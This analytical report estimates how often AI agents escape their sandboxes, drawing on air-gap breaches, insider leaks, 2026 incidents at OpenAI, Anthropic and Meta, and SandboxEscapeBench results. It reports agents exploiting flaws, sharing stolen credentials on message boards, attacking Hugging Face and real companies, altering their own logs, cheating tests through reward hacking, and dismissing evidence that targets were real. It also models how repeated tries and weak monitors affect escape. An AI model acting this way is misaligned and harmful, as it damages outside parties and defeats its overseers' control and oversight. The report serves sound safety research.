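The Japanese case is unusual because it provides a partial denominator, the number of computers checked. Investigators examined about 480 computers and found that more than 50 had at some point been connected to an infected drive, according to CyberInsider. Nearly half of those were on isolated networks. However, the army says the malware did not spread to the computers it reached, and the investigators checked them because they already knew of an infected drive. The figure of roughly one in ten therefore reflects how widely a few drives circulated in one investigation, and we can't use it as the chance that an air gap fails.

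### An attacker outside and an AI inside

Even a reliable rate for outside attackers would need adjusting before we applied it to an AI. The main differences are these:

| Outside attacker | AI agent in a sandbox | Effect on the estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Has to get code in first | Already runs code inside | Raises it |
| Has little control over code behind the gap | Can look around and change its plan | Raises it |
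| Is trying to cross the barrier | Is usually working on an assigned task | Lowers it |
| Can spend years on one target | Has hours or days in each run | Lowers it, though there are many runs |
| Can fail and try again from a safe base | Works on its keeper's machines, under its keeper's eye | Lowers it |
| Has money and staff, and can recruit someone on site | Has to persuade or trick people into helping | Lowers it, most of all for a true air gap |

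It is easy to overrate the advantage an AI gets from starting inside the network. In most of the toolkits ESET studied, the USB drives that brought the code in also took the stolen files out, so an attacker who had found a way in had largely found a way out too. An AI starts inside without having found any such route, so its position helps it little if nobody carries drives out of the room.

An AI's ability to adapt probably matters more. About half of the toolkits in ESET's survey could only send data out, so the attackers couldn't give their code new commands once it was inside the isolated network. Most of the others accepted just a few simple commands, which had to wait for the next USB drive. An AI agent can examine the machines around it, try something and, if that fails, try something else within minutes. How well current models do this is a separate question, but the malware in the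 survey couldn't do anything comparable.

On the other hand, the people who built those toolkits all wanted to cross an air gap, while in most AI runs the agent doesn't try to escape. If we knew how often determined attackers succeed, we would have to multiply that rate by the chance that an agent tries to get out. That chance might be small for a routine coding task and much larger for a hard test whose answers are just outside the sandbox. The result would still leave out accidental escapes, such as Anthropic's six runs, in which the models used a connection that people had left open.

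Attackers benefit greatly from having time and a safe place to prepare. Stuxnet's makers apparently had about four years before it reached Natanz, and mistakes made on their own computers would not have alerted Iran. An AI agent's failed escape attempts leave traces on its developer's computers, so the developer can stop the run and fix the weakness before the next one starts. This protects the developer only if somebody checks. The Japanese army required a virus scan, but its staff didn't do it. In the ten-year intrusion, the attackers could switch off the records of their own activity. An agent that gained control of the machine holding its logs might be able to do the same, which is a good reason to keep the logs on a separate machine.

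The type of barrier may matter more than anything in the table. Most AI agents don't work behind an air gap, and their sandbox usually runs on a computer connected to the company's network, with software filtering the traffic. The ten-year intrusion is therefore a closer precedent than Stuxnet, because its protected machines also had no direct internet access but were connected to others that did. Unlike those intruders, OpenAI's agents started inside and got out through a service in their test environment.

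For an agent in an ordinary sandbox, the history of break-ins to air-gapped networks probably understates the risk of escape, because a sandbox is a weaker barrier than an air gap and the agent is already inside it. For an AI on a computer with no connections at all, the same history probably overstates the risk. Nearly every known break-in depended on people carrying drives back and forth, and an AI would have to get someone to do that for it.

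### Is a human insider a better comparison?

India's air force chief, Ashutosh Dixit, said in November 2026 that nobody can mount a cyberattack on his force's air-gapped networks, so the danger comes from insiders. Some of the toolkits ESET studied support that worry, because they seem to have needed a collaborator on site to prepare the drive and run the code. An insider also has the AI's main advantage, permission to use the machines.

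One of the best-documented cases involves Joshua Schulte, a programmer who wrote hacking tools for the CIA on a closed network. In April 2016, after managers had taken away some of his administrator privileges, Schulte used access he had secretly kept to copy a huge archive of the agency's tools. WikiLeaks began publishing the material as Vault 7 in March 2017. The three toolkits that ESET knew only from documents come from this leak. A jury convicted Schulte in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes.

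The CIA's internal inquiry found that the agency had not noticed the theft until WikiLeaks announced it, almost a year later. Nobody monitored what users did on that network, staff shared administrator passwords, and the network had no effective controls on removable drives. The inquiry added that if a foreign government had taken the files and kept quiet, the CIA might still not have known.

Schulte resembles a capable AI agent more closely than Stuxnet's makers do. He didn't need to break in, he knew the system because he worked on it every day, and he made his own opening instead of waiting for a colleague's mistake. The theft is a particularly good precedent for an AI copying its weights out, because weights are files, and copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing appears to be missing. But we can't estimate from this case how often a watched insider avoids detection, since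 the CIA wasn't watching. An AI company that records every command is better placed to catch a theft than the CIA was, provided that someone reads the records.

The number of insiders who could leak secrets is also roughly known, which helps in estimating how often they do. About four million people held an American security clearance in 2016. If ten of them leaked secrets on a large scale each year, a number made up for illustration, the rate would be 2.5 per million a year. Even if that count were real and included the leakers nobody caught, it would be a mistake to apply the rate to AI. The rate would be low mainly because few clearance holders want to leak and most of those who do are afraid of prison. It would be weak evidence of whether the barriers could stop someone who had decided to try.

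The comparison is still a poor fit in several respects, some of which make an AI easier to contain. An employee can walk out with a drive in a pocket, whereas an AI needs a network connection or a helper. An employee can also hold a grudge for months, while an agent normally loses its memory of a task when the run ends, unless it has left notes that a later run can read. But employers have long experience of what deters people, and nobody knows whether the threat of being shut down or retrained deters an AI or gives it a reason to escape.

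The most serious problem is that employees differ from one another, while copies of a model don't. An agency whose vetting misses one disloyal programmer has one leaker, but if training leaves a model inclined to break out in certain situations, every run that meets such a situation is a risk. If a thousand independent runs each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of escape, there will be one escape on average and a 63% chance of at least one. Suppose instead that one model in a thousand has a flaw that makes it escape every time, and the others never escape. A thousand runs of one randomly chosen model still produce one escape on average, but there is a 99.9% chance of none and a 0.1% chance of a thousand.

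## What happened when AI agents got out of their test environments in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of AI agents acting on systems the companies had meant to keep them out of. Unlike the long histories of containment failures in laboratories and isolated networks, these cases involved AI. OpenAI's agents worked together, while each of Anthropic's models worked alone.

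### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In its technical report, OpenAI traces the events that led to the July attack back to May. Many of the sandboxes where OpenAI trains and tests agents have no direct internet access. The agents still need to install software, so the company ran an internal package service and let many sandboxes share one login to it.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't download. It left a note on the package service asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents came across notes like this and added their own. The shared login already let them write to the service, so they didn't have to exploit a flaw to leave notes. By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, partly with information from the notes.

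On 26 June the agents went further and gained administrator-level control of the package service. OpenAI was running them through ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Their activity brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it had identified, told the supplier about the flaw and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

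The repair lasted about a day. On 8 July agents reached the internet through a separate flaw, unknown to both OpenAI and the supplier, and set up a new message board. They suspected that Hugging Face held material related to their test. On 10 July one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board for the others. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to one group of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked one other outside service and parts of OpenAI's own research network. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public, OpenAI connected its agents with it.

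OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that began on 8 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that roughly 1,200 of the agents used the main message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. For the investigation, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning.

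More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of the first message, as did agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. METR warns that its data missed a small fraction of the activity, and that it had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable for much of the reading. Some of the agents under investigation had also altered parts of their own records. The two totals are therefore approximate, but an error large enough to change the overall account seems unlikely, because METR had the messages as well as the transcripts.

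### Anthropic's models and the open connection

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. All three took place in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercises, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic left the machines online.

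Anthropic's total is four incidents, involving seven runs. The company reported three of them in July, which involved six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the first search had missed, also from machines with internet access. One of these transcripts contained the fourth incident, from January 2026. It would be wrong to give the rate as "four in 141,006", because the fourth incident was not among the runs in that count.

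| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | 1 | Broke its own target by accident, tried eight times to quit the task, then gained administrator access to a stranger's machine |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security firm's database |
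| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped after recognising that it was real |

The details of the January incident come from SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. Each of the seven runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, much longer than a single exchange with a chatbot.

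After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of subagents, which handle parts of an agent's task. A first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four again is a good sign that the search could detect such incidents. But Anthropic relied on Claude to judge Claude's own behavior, and the reported result does not rule out any number of milder cases.

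Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had dismissed evidence that their targets were real. But nobody at Anthropic disputes how the models got online.

### One fault at three companies

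Irregular was also testing models for other developers. On 29 July it notified OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the public internet during exercises that should have been isolated. According to OpenAI (2026), the fictional target in one test had the same name as a real website. The model broke into the real site and operated it with credentials it had found. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 incident involved the same kind of name clash, so the two may well have come from the same exercise, though neither company has named the site.

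Meta disclosed a third case on 5 August. One of its models had exploited a vulnerability in an outside company's service during a test by Irregular, as reported by Hamit (2026) in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*. Irregular called it "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*.

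This makes six incidents at three developers. All six occurred in one testing firm's environments, and all apparently came from the same fault that affected Anthropic's runs.

Suppose each testing firm has a one-in-ten chance of leaving a connection on in a given year, a figure invented for this example. The chance that three developers all have the problem is then one in a thousand if they use separate firms, but one in ten if they all use the same one. The three disclosures within a week therefore give us little more information about how often testing firms make this mistake than one would have.

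The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* draws a similar conclusion, describing Anthropic's cases as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent model failures. That is right about how the models got online, but the shared fault doesn't explain what they did next. Four versions of Claude, at least one OpenAI model and a Meta model all used the connection to break into real systems. We have one piece of evidence about how often people leave an opening and several about whether a model will use one. Those several aren't fully independent either, because the models were attempting similar exercises and developers train their models in similar ways.

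The Hugging Face attack is another kind of common-cause failure. About 700 agents took part, but they depended on the same weak package service and coordinated through one message board, so an agent that learned something useful could tell the rest. The May and July episodes may not be independent either, because OpenAI found that the agents that set up the July board had trained while the earlier board existed.

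### Incidents disclosed since September

More cases have come to light since then, most of them less serious. On 4 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had been using a German wiki for programmers as a message board since May. Outside researchers had found more than 15,000 edits in which agents shared ways to cheat on tasks and get round OpenAI's restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout*. If OpenAI had given these agents internet access for another purpose, they misused that access rather than escaped, but they were still writing on someone else's website.

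OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks. It acknowledged the incident the day after the report and said the industry had no clear standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*. Laboratories in Canada have to report incidents to a public agency, whereas most of what we know about AI incidents depends on what companies choose to publish. In this case, outsiders found the evidence first.

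In October, Anthropic published a set of incidents that it considers less serious than the break-ins. A Claude model had sent police a false tip about a murder, and Claude agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. The phrase "similar or worse severity" can leave out incidents like these. OpenAI had also reported that its agents interacted in unintended ways with the websites of several American agencies, including the Census Bureau.

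The case OpenAI disclosed on 18 November is better described as a near miss. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

Anthropic's account still lacks an outside check. In September, METR agreed to investigate the four break-ins, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that the agreement ran for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend it. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covers the company's use of AI in its own research and is separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR does not appear to have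 published any findings on the break-ins by early December. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check that incident, but for the other three we rely mostly on the company's own account.

METR (2026) also searched its own records, and reported at the end of August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders during its evaluations. We can't include this result in a rate without knowing the number of runs, but it is a reminder that organisations with nothing to report get less attention.

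Anthropic found its incidents because it searched for them after OpenAI's announcement, and the January one had gone unnoticed for about seven months. So the burst of disclosures doesn't prove that escapes suddenly became common in the summer of 2026. Earlier years may appear free of escapes partly because nobody has searched them as thoroughly, though the models of those years were also less able to break into systems.

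### From three incidents to a rate

Anthropic's first review found three break-ins in 141,006 runs, which works out to 2.1 per 100,000 runs.

To see how much chance could have affected this figure, we can treat the count as a Poisson variable, the standard model for rare events that happen independently and at a constant rate. If the average number of incidents in 141,006 runs were below 0.62, Anthropic would have had less than a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more. If the average were above 8.77, it would have had less than a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer. Dividing these two values by the number of runs gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 6.2 incidents per 100,000 runs.

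| What we count as one event | Events | Per 100,000 runs | 95% Poisson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run with a break-in | 6 | 4.3 | 1.6 to 9.3 |
| An incident, as Anthropic defines it | 3 | 2.1 | 0.4 to 6.2 |
| A shared cause | 1 | 0.7 | 0.02 to 4.0 |

The interval in the middle row assumes that the three incidents were independent, which they clearly weren't. If Irregular had closed the connection, probably none of them would have happened. Counting them as one event lowers the rate to 0.7 per 100,000 and widens the interval so that its upper bound is about 200 times its lower bound.

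Even the bottom row isn't quite right, because it still divides by runs. Misconfigurations happen when somebody sets up a test environment, so running a properly sealed environment another 50,000 times provides almost no evidence about whether the next one will be sealed. It would be better to divide by the number of separately configured environments, which may be very small. Suppose, for illustration, that the 141,006 runs came from 20 environments and one was faulty. The rate would then be 5% per environment, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 25%.

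The larger search doesn't solve this problem. Its transcripts include subagents' logs, which are not runs, and most of the added transcripts had little to do with breaking into computers. Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts gives a rate of one in 120 million, more than 2,500 times lower than the first rate, but we learn little from it about the situation in which the incidents occurred. The figure of 2.1 per 100,000 is more useful, if it is applied only to cyber tests.

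In its *Incident Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cyber test in which it deliberately gave agents internet access, so it doesn't regard the case as a sandbox escape. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but in 10 of the 122 runs they took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with five other models.

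The 21% includes lesser actions, and the most serious attempts failed, so it is not a break-in rate. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and other material on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol also reused a login token that another developer's agent had left exposed. Still, the 21% is about five thousand times Anthropic's rate of 4.3 runs per 100,000. Test conditions probably explain much of the gap. AISI's agents had an open connection in every run and a hard task that sometimes looked impossible because of faults in the prompt. Anthropic says Claude could have obtained internet access in all 141,006 of its runs, but far fewer may have been on machines that were online. If so, the chance of a break-in in each of those online runs would be much higher.

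The rate in OpenAI's case depends heavily on whether we count agents or incidents. METR's "tens of thousands" of agents could mean anywhere from 20,000 to 90,000, so the 700 attackers were between 0.8% and 3.5% of the agents launched. That is well over a hundred times Anthropic's rate per run. If we count the whole attack as one incident, the rate is between 1.1 and 5 per 100,000 agents, which is close to Anthropic's 2.1. This agreement is partly a coincidence, since we are looking at this batch of tests because it went wrong, and OpenAI ran many other tests that would lower the rate if we could count them.

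All of these rates come from unusual tests in which the developers or their partners had told the agents to attack computers and had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, to measure what the models could do. Agents that help with spreadsheets or ordinary programming have less reason to break into anything and, in released products, more filters to get past. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely to arise in ordinary use. That is plausible, but OpenAI's first message board arose from training tasks unrelated to hacking.

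The rates also cover only agents acting on outside systems, not models copying their own weights out, which didn't happen in any of Anthropic's seven runs. Those tests ran on separate machines with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems, so Claude would have had to break into those systems to take anything from them.

### Who made the opening?

The 2026 cases divide fairly cleanly into those where people left an opening and those where the agents made one. The first group includes the live connections at Irregular and AISI, though AISI left its connection on deliberately. In July, OpenAI's agents made their own opening by exploiting a flaw.

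The unit again determines which kind looks more important. The table below leaves out AISI's runs, where the connection was intentional, and the May events, for which OpenAI gives no total number of agents.

| | Opening left by people (Irregular's environments) | Opening made by agents (Hugging Face) |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying causes | 1 | 1 |
| Incidents | 6 | 1 |
| Runs | At least 9 | About 700 |

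People left the opening in six of the seven incidents, but almost 99% of the agent runs that attacked outsiders were part of the seventh, where agents had made the opening. The six openings left by people had a single cause, as did the one made by agents, so we can't say which kind is more common. Both have happened, and a record of human error alone, such as the Canadian laboratory data, would have missed the larger attack.

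Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports no example of a model breaking through the boundary of the company's internal sandboxes to reach forbidden outside resources. Anthropic did find several misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a break-in elsewhere. The search covered recent tests of unreleased models, so it can't rule out earlier cases. But it does suggest that mistakes in setting up sandboxes are much more common than incidents like the four that were publicised.

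The division is less clear in OpenAI's case. The agents found the flaw themselves, but OpenAI had connected its sandboxes to a shared service that offered a route to the internet, and restarted the tests soon after agents had taken control of that service. Without such a service, the agents would have had less to attack. Anthropic now asks outside testers to block every connection from a sandbox except the one to the model, which would close both this kind of route and the kind Irregular left open.

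A way out that one agent creates can also stay open after its run ends. Most of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have to discover their own way out, because they found a message board where others had already posted credentials, working methods and instructions. An agent that OpenAI launched on 11 July had a way out from the start, much as Claude did in Irregular's environment.

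## How much does it matter that an AI can look for a way out?

The main reason to think that past containment failures understate the risk from AI is that an AI can search for an exit. A microbe leaves a laboratory only if an accident carries it out, whereas an AI agent can test one barrier after another, remember what failed and concentrate on whichever looks weakest. Bostrom raises the same worry with his example of a processor that works as a radio transmitter, since engineers can block only the exits they have thought of.

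OpenAI's agents searched as a group in July 2026. METR found that one agent coordinated others and sent them hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received a job that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments to help the rest, even though doing so could have ruined their own chance of passing the test. The group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone.

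### Why accident statistics mislead about an adversary

Engineers often estimate the risk of an accident by giving each step in a chain of failures a probability and multiplying the probabilities. The US Department of Homeland Security has also used this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, for terrorism. Brown and Cox argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that the method works for earthquakes and tornadoes but not for people who research their options before they act.

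In one of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Both sides initially believe that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, but the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. An analyst who ignores this will predict plan B and spend the whole defence budget there. However, there is a 40% chance that the attacker will learn B would fail and switch to A, which is undefended. Brown and Cox calculate that splitting the budget between the two targets would save more lives.

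With the same numbers, an attacker who does no research picks B and succeeds 60% of the time. Research raises that to 72% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), although neither plan becomes easier.

Information can also deter attackers. If this attacker can research both plans, then 28% of the time they will learn that neither works and won't attack. Brown and Cox count this as the lowest risk in the example. But every attack now succeeds, so the defender suffers a successful attack 72% of the time instead of 60%.

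Another of their examples shows how historical records can mislead. In the invented data, type B attacks worked more often than type A attacks for both skilled attackers (91% against 50%) and unskilled ones (10% against 5%). Yet type A had the higher overall success rate (46% against 11%) and so looked like the weak point, mainly because skilled attackers had used it for nearly all their attempts. A containment barrier with a good record might likewise be one that nobody capable has attacked.

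Brown and Cox had criticised work by Ezell and his colleagues. Ezell objected that they had only repackaged limitations his own paper had identified. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that he had not answered any of their examples. The examples are hypothetical, so they show that the error is possible, but not how large it usually is.

In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents' behaviour depended on what they believed about the defence. According to METR, they worked out within hours how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They didn't just submit the answers, because they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had got them. The attack grew out of their efforts to get round this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built. No record of laboratory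 accidents could have helped anyone predict the attack.

### What repeated tries do to three barriers

Searching for a way out could make escape far more likely. Suppose an AI sits behind three independent barriers, each of which fails 1% of the time. A single accident would get through all three one time in a million (0.01³). An agent that gets 100 independent tries at each barrier in turn has a 63% chance of passing any one of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Its chance of passing all three is about 25% (0.63³), roughly 250,000 times that of the accident.

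Most of the increase comes from the agent keeping its progress. If it had to start over after each failure, 100 tries would give it only a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past all three barriers.

| Assumption (each barrier fails 1% of the time) | Chance of passing all three |
|---|---|
| One chance event | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 tries, each at all three barriers together | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 tries at each barrier in turn | About 1 in 1,100 |
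| 100 tries at each barrier in turn | About 1 in 4 |
| The same, but each failed try has a 10% chance of ending the run | About 1 in 1,300 |
| The same, but each failed try has a 50% chance of ending the run | About 1 in 130,000 |
| 1% of barriers have a flaw and the rest have none | 1 in 1,000,000, however many tries |

Even unreliable alarms greatly reduce an agent's chance of escaping. If operators notice just one failed try in ten and stop the agent for good, its chance in a single run falls from 25% to less than 0.1%, or about one in 1,300. But if a developer launches 10,000 agents under the same conditions, and their chances are independent, about eight can be expected to escape. The one-in-ten detection rate is an assumption, and real monitors may notice more or fewer failed tries.

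The assumption that each try is independent is doubtful for software, because the same attempt on the same program usually gives the same result. A barrier either has a flaw that an agent could exploit or it doesn't. If 99 barriers in 100 have no flaw, no number of attempts will get an agent through those 99.

Searching still helps if accidents expose only some of the flaws. Suppose one barrier in ten has a flaw, and a chance event exposes that flaw one time in ten. Each barrier then fails by accident 1% of the time, as before. An agent that always finds any flaw that exists would pass all three barriers once in a thousand attempts. This is a thousand times the rate at which all three would fail by accident, though far below 25%. To estimate how much searching helps, we would therefore need to know how many flaws accidents have not yet exposed, which we can't learn from a record of accidents.

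Whether the barriers are independent also matters. If one stolen password opens all three, the agent needs to succeed only once, and its chance of escape rises to 63%. When there are several routes out instead of several layers, an agent can choose among them. If nine of ten doors each fail once in a thousand tries and the tenth fails once in five, something that reaches a door at random gets out about 2% of the time, while an agent that knows which door is bad gets out 20% of the time.

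### How well models escape when told to

In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy divided AI containment into seven problems, including information leaks, manipulation of people and cyberattacks from inside the box. SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests from AISI and the University of Oxford, measures the last of these. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 tasks. In each, an agent inside a container has to read a file outside it. A container is a common kind of sandbox that separates programs from the rest of a computer without giving them their own machine. The testers keep the container inside a second, stronger sandbox, so an agent that escapes the first still can't reach real systems.

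The testers deliberately put a known flaw in each container and tell the agent to escape, but they don't tell it which flaw to use. Nobody monitors the agent or tries to stop it, and it doesn't need to be discreet. Security experts rated the tasks from 1 to 5 for difficulty. They expected an experienced professional to need less than ten minutes for the easiest and one to two hours for the hardest.

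The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with five attempts planned for each model at each task.

| Difficulty | Tasks | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 41% | 41% | 69% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
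| 5 | 3 | 0% | 14% | 33% | 47% | 87% |
| All | 18 | 49% | 52% | 66% | 64% | 84% |

These figures come from the paper's full results. Elsewhere it gives 49% and 56% as Opus 4.5's overall score, so small differences in the table don't mean much, but the improvement over time is too large to explain that way. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary of the original results, reports that no model had solved the hardest tasks. Within about two months of the paper's first release, the testers had to add an update because Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had solved every task at least once in five attempts. The public version of the test can no longer distinguish a model at that level from a better one.

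Part of the improvement may come from a larger token budget. The testers let the newer models use 100 million tokens (fragments of text they read and write) per attempt, forty times the older models' limit. In the original tests, each tenfold increase in the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Many attempts cost only about a dollar each, so an agent, or a person misusing one, could afford many.

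Mythos Preview solved both tasks rated 4 even though only three of its ten attempts succeeded, which shows the value of repeated tries. Overall, it failed 14 of its 90 attempts, and each time it had crashed its own sandbox and could do nothing more. Marchand and colleagues note that a crash in a real deployment would attract attention, so an agent might not get the other four tries at a task.

The testers also tried to separate finding a flaw from using it. When they told Opus 4.5 which kind of flaw to look for, its success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled, so much of its difficulty was finding the flaw. The same hints made little difference to GPT-5 once it had a reasonable budget. Marchand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 had learned useful things about its surroundings by exploring without a hint.

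The best evidence for the search argument came from the testers' own mistakes. While they were building the tasks, models found four ways out that the testers hadn't intended, two of them through default login settings in the outer layer. The testers were security specialists focused on escape, so if they left four extra holes in 18 tasks, ordinary software teams probably leave more. A count of accidents would have missed these holes because no one had found them by accident.

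An 84% success rate is the chance that a model gets out when the container definitely has a flaw, someone has told the model to find it, and nobody is watching. It is not an overall escape rate. According to AISI, every successful escape in the original tests used a flaw that was already public, so careful configuration and timely updates would have closed those flaws. But the tests leave out flaws that nobody knows about, and OpenAI's agents found and used some of those in July.

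### Would an agent try?

Some models gave up even when told to escape. GPT-5.2 scored 27% on SandboxEscapeBench, compared with about 50% for the older GPT-5. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 quit before it ran out of budget, often after asking for proof that it had permission. Opus 4.5 never quit early. A forecast based only on ability would miss this difference and would poorly predict what a model does when nobody has told it to escape.

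The models in the 2026 incidents had no such order. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that Claude had any goal beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what it was doing. To see how common the behaviour was, the company tested its models in simulations of the situations. In one, a hacking exercise has no solution within the permitted area, and the model can reach what looks like the real internet. In another, a model gets an ordinary programming job that it can't finish without probing or breaching its sandbox.

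| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave its sandbox in the programming jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% of runs | 70% of runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The first set of percentages is not an escape rate, because "severely harmful" covers deceiving a person or using a false identity as well as breaking into another party's system. The two tests also rank the models differently. Anthropic's chart puts the older Sonnet 4.6 above Mythos 5 for leaving its sandbox, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to do so. A general tendency to escape does not seem to explain why Mythos 5 was so harmful in the hacking exercise.

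Anthropic advises caution about the absolute figures. An automated tester plays the other characters in the simulation and tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates. Nobody knows how often a model doing real work faces an impossible task with unclear limits. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had said it thought at least part of the situation was fake, which was true.

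Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation during the real incident, which makes that last point less reassuring. Anthropic replayed the incident from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. Mythos 5 continued when the evidence that its surroundings were real became stronger, and stopped only when that evidence became unmistakable. A model that tends to reach whatever conclusion lets it continue could behave the same way inside and outside a test.

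Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. In replays from that stage of the incident, it took some action against the company's site 69% of the time. Adding proof that the business was real barely changed the rate, which was 67%. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read material and changed nothing. A firm message from the operator cut the rate to zero.

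Clear instructions can work as a barrier for at least some models. They were not enough for OpenAI's agents. Many of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised it was outside their task.

### Does searching require a wish to escape?

The incidents suggest that an AI can look for exits without any desire for freedom, although a common reply to the search argument is that today's models lack that desire and so have no reason to look. METR reports that the OpenAI agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those to which OpenAI had mistakenly given an impossible task. They were trying to get a passing score, and the information they needed seemed to be behind a barrier. An agent in that position searches the barrier to complete its task, just as it would search a file or a manual.

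Persistence makes this worse. Developers train agents to keep going when a first approach fails, because users want the job done. An agent normally stops when it finds a solution, but if the task is impossible, it may go on to try things that a less determined agent would never consider. Models can also recognise a dead end, as the early version of Opus 4.6 did when it tried to quit its broken task. But the quit command didn't work, and the model then looked elsewhere.

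Anthropic suspects that the main cause is reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing what the task was meant to measure. A model rewarded in training for getting around small restrictions may also try to get around larger ones. Anthropic tested eight standard Claude models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none attacked the simulated site. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in ways that encouraged reward hacking attacked it in 38% of runs. The exploits were easy, so the models differed in willingness rather than skill.

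Whether a model wants to escape does affect what it does next. An agent that leaves its sandbox to pass a test has no obvious reason to copy itself elsewhere or keep running once the test is over. A model that wanted to be free would have reason to do both, and to behave well until it found a good opening. Brown and Cox similarly argue that an attacker who waits for favourable conditions strikes less often but succeeds more. The models in these incidents didn't wait in this way, so we could learn little from their failure rates about a model that did.

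A forecast therefore has to account for the tasks an AI is given as well as the number of runs. An AI might never look for a way out in a thousand runs on solvable problems, but could search for one with determination in a few dozen runs on a broken test. Pathogen records have no equivalent, because a virus doesn't behave differently when the experiment is badly designed.

### Keepers as exits

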